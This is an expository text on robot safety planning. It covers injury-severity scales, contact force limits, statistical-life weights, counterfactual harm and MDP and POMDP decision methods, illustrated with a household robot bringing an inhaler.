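*Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) applies a limit of 280 N to a brief contact with an arm whose effective mass is 5.6 kg. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg and the tissue stiffness is 75 N per millimetre, the maximum speed is about 0.54 m/s. If the arm is against a wall and can't recoil, it behaves like an infinitely heavy mass, and the maximum falls to 0.32 m/s. If the robot then keeps pressing, the 140 N limit for sustained contact applies, and the maximum falls to 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification changes the force limit for sustained contact but doesn't change the masses for a limb that can't move, and they recommend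 changing the masses too.

The effective masses often differ considerably from the parts' actual masses. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification counts it as 2 kg because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg instead of about 10 kg, since a standing person can't pull her leg away. For the robot, the specification adds the load it carries to half the mass of its moving parts. As Zanella and colleagues note, this estimate is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it is too low and allows too high a speed.

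The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, includes these limits unchanged in an annex. As Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the annex is guidance, but the main text requires measurements of the forces and pressures in contacts between people and robots. The standard excludes consumer products for home use and service robots that interact with the public, so it would not cover the hallway robot.

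The limits also mark only where pain begins. The expected-harm sum requires the severity of each contact, and the limits can't be used to estimate how much worse a contact at three times the limit would be than one at twice the limit. A planner could use them to rule out actions, or to set severity to zero for contacts below the limit. For contacts above it, the planner needs injury data.

Few injury data exist for robots because researchers can't deliberately injure volunteers, so they test substitutes for human tissue. Sami Haddadin and co-workers used such substitutes to begin a database of hand injuries from sharp and pointed objects. *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024) reports initial experiments with substitutes for a hand that is free to recoil.

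*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that no ISO standard at the time gave force limits for sharp contacts, and derives its own from limits on contact energy. The experimenters fitted a robot arm with an edge, a wedge, a sheet and a blunt tool and drove it against a measuring device that imitates the stiffness of the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest and face. They measured each combination five times, and the robot's controller kept the force of the initial impact within the limits for all of them. This shows that a robot can respect such limits, but any estimate of how badly those forces would injure a person still depends on the energy limits used to derive them.

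### A fall at walking pace

Suppose a 60 kg robot moving at 1 m/s bumps into a standing woman who also weighs 60 kg. Her velocity changes by 0.5 m/s, which gives her a 0.8% risk of serious injury on the invented curve for pedestrians, barely above the 0.7% for no impact. This estimated risk is the same whether she is 25 or 85.

If the bump knocks her over, however, the fall causes most of the injury. A hip that drops freely from 80 cm hits the floor at about 4 m/s, eight times the change in velocity from the bump. The robot's kinetic energy is 30 joules, while her fall can release about 470. The severity therefore depends mainly on whether she keeps her balance and how strong her bones are, and the equation includes neither.

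The robot can deal with this by treating a fall as a separate outcome. Suppose a 25-year-old falls in 2% of such bumps and has a serious injury in 1% of those falls, while an 85-year-old falls in 30% and has a serious injury in 10%. These are invented figures, but they show how far apart the risks can be:

- For the younger woman, 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.
- For the older woman, 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, or 1 in 33.

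The older woman's risk is 150 times as high. A robot that ignored this would have too little reason to slow down for her.

Pickering and Burnham list age, vehicle type and impact speed as the three main influences on a pedestrian's injuries, but hold age fixed to simplify both the model and the ethics. Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age, gender and quality of life to comply with the requirements of ethics committees. The worry is that a machine might value an old person's life less than a young person's. But using age to predict an injury is different from using it to value a life, and here it would give the older woman more protection. Instead of estimating age, a robot could also look for a walking frame or an unsteady gait, which are more direct evidence that someone might fall.

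### Humanoid robots

A wheeled robot that loses power usually stops where it is, but a two-legged one can fall on someone. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded accident events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common was a fall onto a person, with 18 events (14.3%), followed by a blow from an arm or the torso, with 15 (11.9%). Crushing or pinching while handing something over accounted for 12, and a person's startled reaction for 8. These counts help a designer decide which outcomes to include in the expected-harm sum, but they don't show how likely each outcome is or how badly the people were hurt.

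Studies of robot falls have mostly measured the effects on the robot. *SafeFall* (2025) uses more than 5,000 simulated falls to test a way of teaching humanoids to fall. It scores each fall by the peak force on the robot, the largest jolt the robot receives and the number of times a protected part, such as the head or a hand, hits something. A robot could score well on all three and still land on a child, because none of them measures harm to people.

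*Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) bears more directly on injury, because soft padding can protect people as well as the robot. The test robot is 1.38 m tall and weighs 42 kg. To compare materials, the experimenters dropped a 5 kg weight from a height of 1 m onto each sample and measured the force transmitted through it. That impact carries about 49 joules. If the robot toppled and its centre of mass dropped by 50 cm, it would release about 206 joules, over four times as much, though spread over more of its body. The drop test shows which padding transmits less force, but estimating the injury to someone under the robot also requires a model of how that force affects the person's head or chest.

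### Spills, poisons and hot stoves

Many household hazards involve no significant physical impact. The harm from hot water depends on its temperature and how much skin it covers, and the harm from a swallowed pill depends on the drug and the child's size. The simplest approach is to set a severity by hand for each kind of accident.

*Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates the severity of accidents caused by robots that break down while carrying something. It divides the robot into its body, the object it carries and the object's contents, and assigns a severity to each pairing of one of these with a nearby person or thing. Hot coffee near a person can have a higher severity than iced water. The planner multiplies each severity by the chance that the pairing leads to an accident if the robot fails.

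Nguyen and colleagues tested their predictions on a simulated arm that carried an object over a table along four paths. They set the severity at 10 for the objects most in need of protection and 2 for the others. The predictions correctly identified the safest path but ranked others badly. One path had a slightly lower predicted impact than another, 0.347 against 0.363, but the simulated drops along it did about eight times as much harm, 3.33 against 0.40. The arm ran each path 60 times and dropped the object in about a quarter of the runs, so each result is based on about 15 drops, and chance may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues also consider their estimate of where a dropped object lands too crude.

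Setting severities by hand is impractical in a house with hundreds of objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using vision-language models, AI systems that interpret images and text together, to estimate severity from what the robot sees. In *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) built a system that uses a language model to estimate severities. For each pair of objects, such as a cup of water and a laptop, the model outputs six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction the carried object could be in relative to the other. A cup above a laptop gets a high weight, and a cup beside it gets a lower one. The model also outputs a distance over which the risk fades. The system uses these numbers to compute a risk field, which assigns a risk value to every point in the space around the robot.

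Lee and colleagues state that the weights represent severity and are not probabilities. The cost of passing through a point depends on four things:

1. The system blends the six weights according to the direction of the point from the hazard.
2. It reduces the result if something is in the way. To do this, it divides the straight-line distance to the hazard by the shortest path around the obstacle.
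3. It converts the reduced weight, u, into a cost of 50u + 999,950u²⁰⁰.
4. It lowers the cost further the longer the path to the hazard is.

The second term in the third step makes the most dangerous places almost forbidden. It has hardly any effect until u is close to 1. A weight of 0.5 gives a cost of 25 and 0.9 gives 45, but 0.99 gives about 134,000. If one language model outputs 0.99 where another outputs 0.9, the cost is therefore about 3,000 times as high.

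Lee and colleagues tested the system in simulated kitchens, scoring each path with risk fields drawn by people, which the planner didn't have. When the robot carried a banana past a hot stove, using the system's risk field reduced the average risk along its path from 0.275 to 0.014 and lengthened the path from 1.45 m to 1.75 m. When it carried water past a laptop, the average risk fell only from 0.58 to 0.41, because the risky area extended far around the laptop. Both tests concern fire or property damage more than injury, but the same method would work for hot water near a person if the person stood still. Lee and colleagues have so far tested it only in scenes where nothing but the robot moves.

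The weights from three language models were also compared with human ratings of 30 pairs of objects, and matched them on whether a pair was risky at all in 27, 28 and 29 cases. This is encouraging, but it tests only whether the weights are zero. The difference between 0.9 and 0.99, which affects the planner far more, needs a separate test.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test how well AI models recognise physical danger. Many of the questions are based on reports in the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System, which records about half a million injuries a year from around 100 US hospitals. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) describes the first version, in which a model reads a situation, such as a custodian having just mopped a school hallway, and an instruction, such as leaving without putting up a warning sign,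 and says whether the instruction is undesirable. The best setup, which included written rules of behaviour in the prompt, agreed with human answers 84.3% of the time. A yes-or-no answer is enough to reject an instruction, but not to estimate S(o).

The second version, from *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), tests judgments of severity directly. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. In one scenario, based on a real case, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must identify the most likely injury and grade it as minor, moderate or severe. It must also predict how a proposed action, such as telling the grandmother, would change the risk, and how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Five people answered each question, and the researchers dropped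 scenarios on which the answers differed too much. Real cases on which people disagree may therefore be harder than those in the benchmark.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the type of injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average, and scored 88.7% on whether it was highly severe. They did worse on questions about actions. The best scores were 74% for the effect of an action and 66% for the severity that remained after it, which is the estimate needed to compare actions. Always answering "severe" would have scored 34% on the remaining severity. Performance also fell when the models had to recognise danger in video instead of text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5.

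These scores date from September 2025, and newer models may well do better. A robot that must watch for danger continuously needs a small, fast model, but GPT-5's two smaller versions scored 19% and 17% lower than the full model at recognising severe injuries. Lee and colleagues reduce the delay by storing the model's answers. Asking a remote language model about a new pair of objects took about two seconds, while retrieving a stored answer took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

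## Putting different harms on one scale

The sum for expected harm can include a scald, a broken hip and a death, so all three need numbers on the same scale. Those numbers must reflect how much worse one injury is than another, as well as their order, because both can affect the robot's choice. Suppose one action is certain to give someone a moderate injury (MAIS 2), while another has a 25% chance of causing a critical one (MAIS 5) and otherwise does no harm. If the robot uses the MAIS grades as severities, the expected harms are 2 and 1.25, so it chooses the second action. If it uses the weights US transport agencies use, 0.047 and 0.593, which rank the injuries in the same order, the expected harms are 0.047 and 0.148, so it chooses the first.

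The distances between the numbers on a scale of harm have to reflect how much worse one harm is than another. One way to measure them is the standard gamble, in which people say how high a risk of death they would accept to avoid an injury that is otherwise certain. If someone would accept a risk of up to 1%, the injury is a hundredth as bad as death for them. We can test any existing scale in the same way, by working out what risk of death it makes equal to a given injury.

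Where the scale puts zero can also matter. When a robot compares actions that affect one person, it can add 500 to the value of every outcome without changing its choice, because each action's total rises by 500. But when it adds up separate injuries, zero has to stand for no harm, because adding 500 to the value of each injury would raise an outcome with three injuries by 1,500 and an outcome with one by only 500.

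### A scale of vital signs

Cloos gave his household robot, the Utilibot, a utility scale that runs from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. He suggested that if a temperature above 108°F (42°C) is fatal, a high fever of 104°F (40°C) might get −800. He thought the scale avoided arbitrary numbers because the best value of a vital sign, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, is a fact about the human species.

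Physiology may determine the two ends of the scale, but it doesn't determine the numbers in between. A temperature of 104°F would score about −150 on a straight line from a normal 98.6°F to 108°F, and no fact about the body settles whether −150 or −800 is right. The standard gamble shows how extreme −800 is. A 90% chance of death and a 10% chance of perfect health has an expected utility of 0.9 × (−1000) + 0.1 × 1000 = −800, the same as the fever. A drug that killed 85% of patients and restored the rest to perfect health would score −700, so the robot would recommend it. Almost nobody would take that drug for a fever that will probably pass in a few days. Vital signs describe a person's condition at one moment, so they leave out how long it lasts, which is much of the difference between a fever and death.

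Adding these values makes the problem worse, because two people with such fevers score −1600, so one death, at −1000, would be preferable. The first Utilibot would not have faced this choice, because Cloos limited it to one user and left a second person to the third version. But one person can have several conditions at once, and Cloos recognised that some of them compound. He proposed a multiattribute utility function, which groups outcomes by their attributes and combines the scores, and in his example the harms from a repeated stroke accumulate. If the function adds the scores, two conditions at −800 give a living patient a lower score than a dead one. Multiplying avoids this. If each condition takes away 90% of the remaining distance between death and perfect health, two take away 99%, and no combination of conditions is worse than death.

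### Serious injury or worse

In the Munich planner, H is the chance of a serious injury or worse, so it doesn't distinguish a serious injury from a death. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to rank death against lifelong disability because they wanted their model to use only relationships that hold regardless of one's ethical views, such as higher speeds causing worse injuries.

That is a reasonable approach to the hardest cases, because people disagree about them. But a planner that adds up H still ranks the two harms as equal, both to each other and to a broken bone that heals in a few months. Suppose two collisions each have an H of 0.2, but all the serious injuries would be MAIS 3 in one and fatal in the other. The planner treats them as equally bad, although the US transport weights make the fatal one 9.5 times as bad.

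The problem is smaller when the planner compares different speeds in the same kind of collision, because a faster impact raises both the chance of serious injury and the chance of death. But H still flattens out as it approaches 1. On the invented curve for pedestrians, speeding up from 20 to 25 m/s raises H only from 93% to 99%, though many people who would survive the slower impact with serious injuries would probably die in the faster one. A planner using H therefore has little reason to brake from 25 to 20 m/s.

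### Fractions of a statistical life

Government agencies have to compare injuries with deaths, and both with money, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* bases the comparison on the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one death on average. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their annual risk of death by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die that year, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The Department based its estimate on nine studies of how much more employers pay for riskier jobs, and it adjusts the figure each year for prices and incomes. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with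 figures updated in March 2026, puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025.

The Department values an injury at a fraction of that amount, according to its MAIS grade. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucks and buses, uses the same fractions in its *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) and adds economic costs such as medical bills and lost work.

| Worst injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value at $14.2 million | Number equal to one death |
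|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 (minor) | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| MAIS 2 (moderate) | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| MAIS 3 (serious) | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| MAIS 4 (severe) | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| MAIS 5 (critical) | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| MAIS 6 (unsurvivable) | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

The fractions originated with Spicer and Miller (2010), who estimated the share of an injured person's remaining quality-adjusted life that each grade of injury takes away. They used an impairment index that the CDC, the US public health agency, describes in a report on its methods. Doctors predicted how people would recover from most kinds of injury, rating mobility, thinking, appearance, senses, pain and daily living over the first year, the next four years and after that. Unlike the Utilibot's scale, these fractions account for how long an injury lasts.

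Suppose a company has to choose between two designs for a delivery robot. Over a year, one would cause 400 minor injuries and the other would kill one person. If each minor injury counts as 0.003 statistical lives, the injuries add up to 400 × 0.003 = 1.2, so the company should choose the design that kills someone. With 300 minor injuries, the total would be 0.9, and the company should choose the design that causes the injuries. Using the same weights, a robot would choose a 1-in-1,000 risk of killing someone over a certain minor injury, because the expected harm is 0.001 statistical lives instead of 0.003.

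Many people would reject both results. One problem is that 0.003 is an average for everyone whose worst injury is minor, and a few of those injuries may cause pain for years. If a bruise reduces someone's quality of life by a tenth for a week, and she has 40 years left to live, she loses about 0.00005 of her remaining life. About 21,000 such bruises would equal one death. A household robot will cause far more bruises than anything else, so it needs finer weights than one per MAIS grade.

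The dollar values also put injuries on the same scale as the benefit of hotter tea. In the hallway example, assume the scald is MAIS 1 and the serious burn is MAIS 3. Compared with waiting, passing slowly then adds 0.004 × $42,600 = $170 of expected harm from scalds and 0.0002 × $1,491,000 = $298 from serious burns, for a total of about $470. Slightly hotter tea isn't worth that much, so the robot should wait, although passing slowly was the better choice with the invented benefits.

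The value of a statistical life is uncertain, and in 2016 the Department had analysts test values from $5.4 million to $13.4 million around its estimate of $9.6 million. This uncertainty affects comparisons between injuries and money, but not comparisons among injuries, since each injury is valued as a fraction of the same amount. Using the lowest value would cut the $470 nearly in half, and the robot would still wait.

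### Years of life

Public health researchers often count disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) instead, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost. A death counts as the number of years the person would otherwise have lived. An injury counts as the number of years the person lives with it, multiplied by a disability weight from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

Critics object that this makes old and disabled people count for less. Saving someone with 50 years left to live counts as 50 years, and saving someone with 10 years left counts as 10. If the second person also has a disability with a weight of 0.4, each of her years counts as 0.6, and the benefit of saving her falls to 6. An act utilitarian can defend the difference in years, because a longer life usually contains more good, but can defend the reduction for disability only if disabled people's lives go that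 much worse, which many disabled people deny.

The Department's scale avoids this for deaths because it counts every death as 1, and its guidance tells analysts not to adjust the value for infants, disabled passengers or the elderly. In April 2024, however, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult figure. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages. The Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw no sound rationale for the 2024 approach.

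### Whether harms add up

If severities simply add up, enough small harms must outweigh a death. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, discuss a puzzle about this from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. It compares three events:

- One person dies prematurely.
- Five million people have a moderate headache.
- Five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.

Most people think the death is worse than the headaches, however many there are. They also think the five million risks are worse than the single death, which fits the expected toll of about five deaths. Yet the headaches seem worse than the risks, since people with headaches accept a risk of about that size when they drive to the pharmacy for medicine. These three judgments form a cycle, so at least one must be rejected if harms can be ranked.

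Beckers and colleagues break the circle by weighting the probabilities. People treat the familiar risk of driving as zero, but they exaggerate frightening new risks, such as the poisonous gas in the story that leads them to judge the risks worse than the death. The two judgments are therefore about different events. This is plausible as psychology, but a robot's designers shouldn't weight probabilities this way, because five million trips at the driving risk will kill about five people however familiar the risk is. Beckers and colleagues suspect that ignoring the risk may partly reflect a real preference, since people value being able to drive when they like. An act utilitarian can count that freedom as a benefit without changing the probabilities.

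Norcross gives up the first judgment and accepts that enough headaches outweigh a death. The alternative is to give death absolute priority over minor harms. A robot could hardly work under that rule, because everything it does carries some risk of death. For example, it would have to break one person's wrist to avoid an extra one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone else.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

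The expected-harm sum counts every injury that follows an action, including those that would have happened anyway. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) instead count only how much worse off the action leaves someone than a default action would have. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A drastic treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive, but Richens and colleagues report that doctors prefer the gentle one because it never kills anyone.

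Their formula for the harm done by an action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y* is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action and *y\** is an outcome it might have had. The harm h is a sum over every *y\**, or an integral if outcomes are continuous. Each term is the probability that the default would have led to *y\**, given what actually happened, multiplied by the utility the person would have gained, or zero if she would have been no better off. Averaging h over the possible outcomes of *a* gives the expected harm before the robot acts. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit.

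With survival worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default, the results are as follows:

| | No treatment | Gentle treatment | Drastic treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (share who survive) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit (would have died, but survive) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm (would have survived, but die) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The 0.1 comes from the 20% of patients whom the drastic treatment kills, half of whom would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected utility equals the default action's plus the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. Expected benefit minus expected harm is 0.3 for both treatments. If harm and benefit rise by the same amount, expected utility doesn't change, so an act utilitarian is indifferent. Under either treatment, 80 of 100 patients live and 20 die, and an act utilitarian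 counts each person equally even though different people die.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where h is the harm and λ sets how much extra weight it gets. With λ = 1, the gentle treatment scores 0.8 and the drastic one 0.7. This penalty can lead to more deaths. If the drastic treatment cured 85% and killed 15%, it would score 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, so the agent would still choose the gentle treatment, and five more patients in every 100 would die than with the drastic one. An act utilitarian will say that those five people have a stronger complaint than anyone the rule protects.

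Avoiding harm is also different from avoiding risk. In another example from the same paper, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice whose return is normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An agent that maximises expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 one. An agent that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, though the trade can only help her, and would rather cancel the investment. An agent that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade, but only when λ is above about 12.

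Calculating expected harm requires a causal model of how each treatment works as well as statistics, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. The two treatments would have identical results in a trial, and from the survival rates alone, the expected harm of either could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 depend on the causal model. When Richens and colleagues applied their method to a dose-response model learned from a randomised trial, it chose considerably less harmful doses than the standard method, without making the drug less effective. A robot would need a similar model of what people around it would have done if it had acted differently.

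### The choice of default

Beckers and colleagues measure harm against a default utility instead of a default action. If an action causes an outcome worth u(o), and an alternative would have led to one worth u(o′), the harm is

max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

where *d* is the default utility, the level below which someone counts as harmed. They use the largest value among the alternatives. Taking a cure as the default, they find that the gentle treatment harms 16% of patients and the drastic one 20%. The 16% are patients who die after the gentle treatment but whom the drastic one would have saved. The 20% are everyone the drastic treatment kills, including those the disease would otherwise have killed, because the treatment is still what caused their deaths.

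Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so refusing to treat looks better than the drastic treatment. By their reasoning, treating nobody would harm the 46% of patients who would die untreated but whom at least one of the treatments would have saved. Refusing to treat does look better to someone who only minimises harm, but Richens and colleagues also count utility, and their rule prefers no treatment to the drastic one only when λ is above 3.

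The same disagreement has since arisen in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatment to the individual patient. As Beckers and colleagues describe the debate, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever treatment raises the average chance of recovery, and Sarvet and Stensrud agree. Mueller and Pearl want to give the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. Their approach would mean treating only if the probability of benefit is more than 1 + λ times the probability of harm. Setting λ to zero gives the standard rule, which is also the act utilitarian's rule.

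Changing the default alone can reverse the choice. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures him completely (utility 1) or kills him (utility 0). If surgery has a 10% chance of killing him, its expected utility is 0.9. With full health as the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery. With the patient's present condition as the default, it is 0 for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so minimising expected harm now favours medication.

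Neither side has a general method for choosing the default. *Counterfactual harm* makes the default part of the question, so one can ask how harmful a drug is compared with a placebo or with standard care. In their earlier paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, as they do in cases of euthanasia. A household robot that keeps mopping while a child pulls a pan off the stove harms nobody if the default is to do nothing, but it harms the child if the default is what a careful babysitter would do. For a car moving at 15 m/s, doing nothing could mean driving straight on or braking to a stop, and the same swerve can be a benefit compared with one and a harm compared with the other.

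## Choosing the action with the least expected harm

Once a robot has probabilities and severities on one scale, choosing an action is mostly arithmetic. For each candidate action, including waiting, the robot calculates every affected person's expected harm and adds the results. It then takes the action with the smallest total:

H(a) = Σ_i Σ_o P(o | a) × S_i(o)

Here S_i(o) is the severity of person *i*'s injury in outcome *o*.

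The robot can work out each person's expected harm separately and add the results, even if what happens to one person affects another. For example, if it knocks someone over in the hallway, it will also be late for the person waiting at the other end. The total is still correct as long as the probabilities of harm to the second person account for that delay.

Suppose a resident with asthma is short of breath, and a household robot is bringing her inhaler. A frail visitor is standing in the hallway. The robot can pass the visitor fast, pass her slowly, or wait until the hallway is clear. It might knock her over, and the resident might have a severe attack before the inhaler arrives. In the following invented figures, severity is a fraction of a death:

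| Candidate action | Visitor's expected harm | Resident's expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass fast | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00050 | 0.0005 × 0.3 = 0.00015 | 0.00065 |
| Pass slowly | 0.002 × 0.02 = 0.00004 | 0.0008 × 0.3 = 0.00024 | 0.00028 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.003 × 0.3 = 0.00090 | 0.00090 |

Passing slowly has the lowest total expected harm. Compared with passing fast, it adds 0.00009 to the resident's expected harm but reduces the visitor's by 0.00046. Waiting has the highest total, although it is the only option that can't hurt the visitor. Over 100,000 such trips, the expected harm would be equivalent to 90 deaths if the robot always waited and 28 deaths if it always passed slowly.

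### Why some robots stand still

If the robot counted only the injuries it causes by moving, the table would no longer include the resident's column. Passing fast would score 0.0005, passing slowly 0.00004 and waiting 0, so the robot would wait. It would also wait in almost any other situation, because every movement carries some risk and no action can score below zero.

A fixed limit on risk can have the same effect. A planner that rejects any action with more than a 0.1% chance of hitting someone would reject both ways of passing the visitor, however badly the resident needed her inhaler.

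Engineers know the freezing robot problem mainly from crowds. Trautman (2013) points out in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a usable path typically exists even when the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the problem partly to overcautious predictions. The planner assumes each person could go almost anywhere, so the predicted positions together cover all the floor in front of the robot.

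The same work argues that a robot could freeze even if it predicted everyone's path exactly, unless it also had a model of how people and robots cooperate to avoid each other. In a dense crowd, a gap may open only because people make room for whoever is coming.

*Frozone* (2020) describes robots that oscillate instead of stopping. Its method predicts which pedestrians could block the robot and marks out the zone they will soon occupy, so that the robot can avoid it early. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) describes freezing as still an open problem. It covers robots that guide blind people and how much control the user should have when the robot gets stuck.

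A robot can therefore freeze because it overestimates the risk of moving or because it ignores the harm of staying put. A better model of the crowd helps only with the overestimate. To account for the harm of staying put, the planner has to predict what will happen to everyone if the robot does nothing, just as it does for any other action. Waiting can also harm bystanders, since someone may trip over a robot stopped in a dark hallway.

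Giving extra weight to harm that the robot causes does not necessarily make it freeze. Under the rule from Richens and colleagues, with waiting as the default, passing slowly harms only the visitor, by 0.00004. The robot would still pass slowly unless the extra weight, λ, exceeded 15.5.

The robot also has to count ordinary benefits. If it were carrying tea, nobody's health would depend on the delivery, so a robot that only minimised harm would never set off. Suppose the hallway is almost empty and the trip has a 1-in-100-million chance of killing someone. At $14.2 million per statistical life, that risk costs 14 cents, and a cup of tea is easily worth more.

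### Planning several steps ahead

In the table, waiting means waiting until the hallway is clear. In practice, the robot could wait ten seconds and look again. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the robot would do afterwards, so it has to compare sequences of actions. Cloos saw that a calculation for a single choice is not enough for this, and proposed a Markov decision process (MDP) instead.

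An MDP describes a task by its possible states, the robot's possible actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward for each state. Harm counts as a negative reward. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every state the robot might enter. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the designer has to define states that include everything that affects what happens next, such as whether the visitor is walking towards the door.

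Write h(s, a) for the harm the robot expects in the next step. The lowest expected harm it can achieve from state *s* onwards is then

V(s) = min over a of [h(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′)]

where the sum is over all the states *s′* that might come next. Designers often multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1. An act utilitarian has no reason to count an injury for less just because it happens later, and a task that is sure to end doesn't need a discount.

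Suppose each ten-second step of waiting adds 0.000025 to the resident's expected harm, and the visitor leaves in any given step with probability 1/30. On average, she takes 30 steps, or five minutes, to leave. Once the hallway is clear, the robot can go fast, with an expected harm of 0.00015 for the resident. The total expected harm of waiting is 30 × 0.000025 + 0.00015 = 0.0009, the same as in the table.

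Policy iteration is one way of finding the best policy:

1. Start with any policy. Here the robot waits while the visitor is in the hallway and goes when it is clear.
2. Calculate the expected harm from each state under that policy. It is 0.0009 with the visitor in the hallway and 0.00015 without her.
3. In each state, check whether a different action now, followed by the old policy, would do better. Passing the visitor slowly costs 0.00028, so it replaces waiting.
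4. Repeat with the new policy until nothing changes. Waiting one step and then passing slowly if the visitor is still there would cost 0.000025 + 1/30 × 0.00015 + 29/30 × 0.00028, or about 0.0003. This is slightly worse than passing slowly now, so the robot has found the best policy.

We can add a state in which the visitor is walking towards the door and has an even chance of being gone in ten seconds. The expected harm of waiting one step is then 0.000025 + 0.5 × 0.00015 + 0.5 × 0.00028 = 0.00024, which is less than 0.00028. In this state the robot should wait, although waiting was the worst of the three original options.

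### Looking or asking first

An MDP assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) instead gives the robot a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state it might be in. The robot updates these probabilities after every observation, so an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides.

For example, the robot may not know whether the visitor has noticed it. Suppose she has in nine cases out of ten. The 1% and 0.2% chances of knocking her over are then averages of two very different cases:

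| | She has noticed the robot | She hasn't noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a knock, passing fast | 0.001 | 0.091 |
| Chance of a knock, passing slowly | 0.0002 | 0.0182 |
| Total expected harm, passing fast | 0.00020 | 0.00470 |
| Total expected harm, passing slowly | 0.00024 | 0.00060 |

If the robot can tell whether she has noticed it by first looking at which way she is facing, it can pass fast when she has and slowly when she hasn't. Its expected harm is then 0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.0006 = 0.00024, instead of 0.00028 for passing slowly every time. Two seconds of looking add 0.000005 for the delay, so looking still reduces expected harm, and would do so for up to about 16 seconds.

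Looking helps here only because what the robot sees can change what it does. If passing slowly were best in both cases, looking would only delay the inhaler. Speaking to the visitor could be better still, because it can change the state as well as reveal it. If a two-second "excuse me" made sure she noticed the robot, the expected harm would fall to 0.000205.

### The design of the Utilibot

Cloos combined most of these methods in the Utilibot, his household robot. Its decision-making software, the Wellnet, has four modules.

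The User Network is a dynamic Bayesian network that estimates the user's health. The user wears a wireless monitor developed by NASA, which sends the robot her heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. She also fills in a medical questionnaire, and the robot records her normal readings so that it can recognise a change. To estimate the probability of a stroke, the network might combine evidence of an earlier stroke, high blood pressure, numbness and an abnormal heart tracing. The robot can also ask her, for example, whether she has crushing chest pain.

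The Environment Network uses the same methods to estimate dangers in the house, including medicines, cleaning products, gases and sharp objects. The Decision Network combines the two and adds actions that suit the current situation from a library of tasks. Each action has preconditions and effects. Heating water, for instance, requires water and a hot stove, and results in hot water. The Decision Network gives each possible outcome a utility, on the scale from death to optimal vital signs. The Wellnet Planner turns all this into an MDP and solves it by policy iteration.

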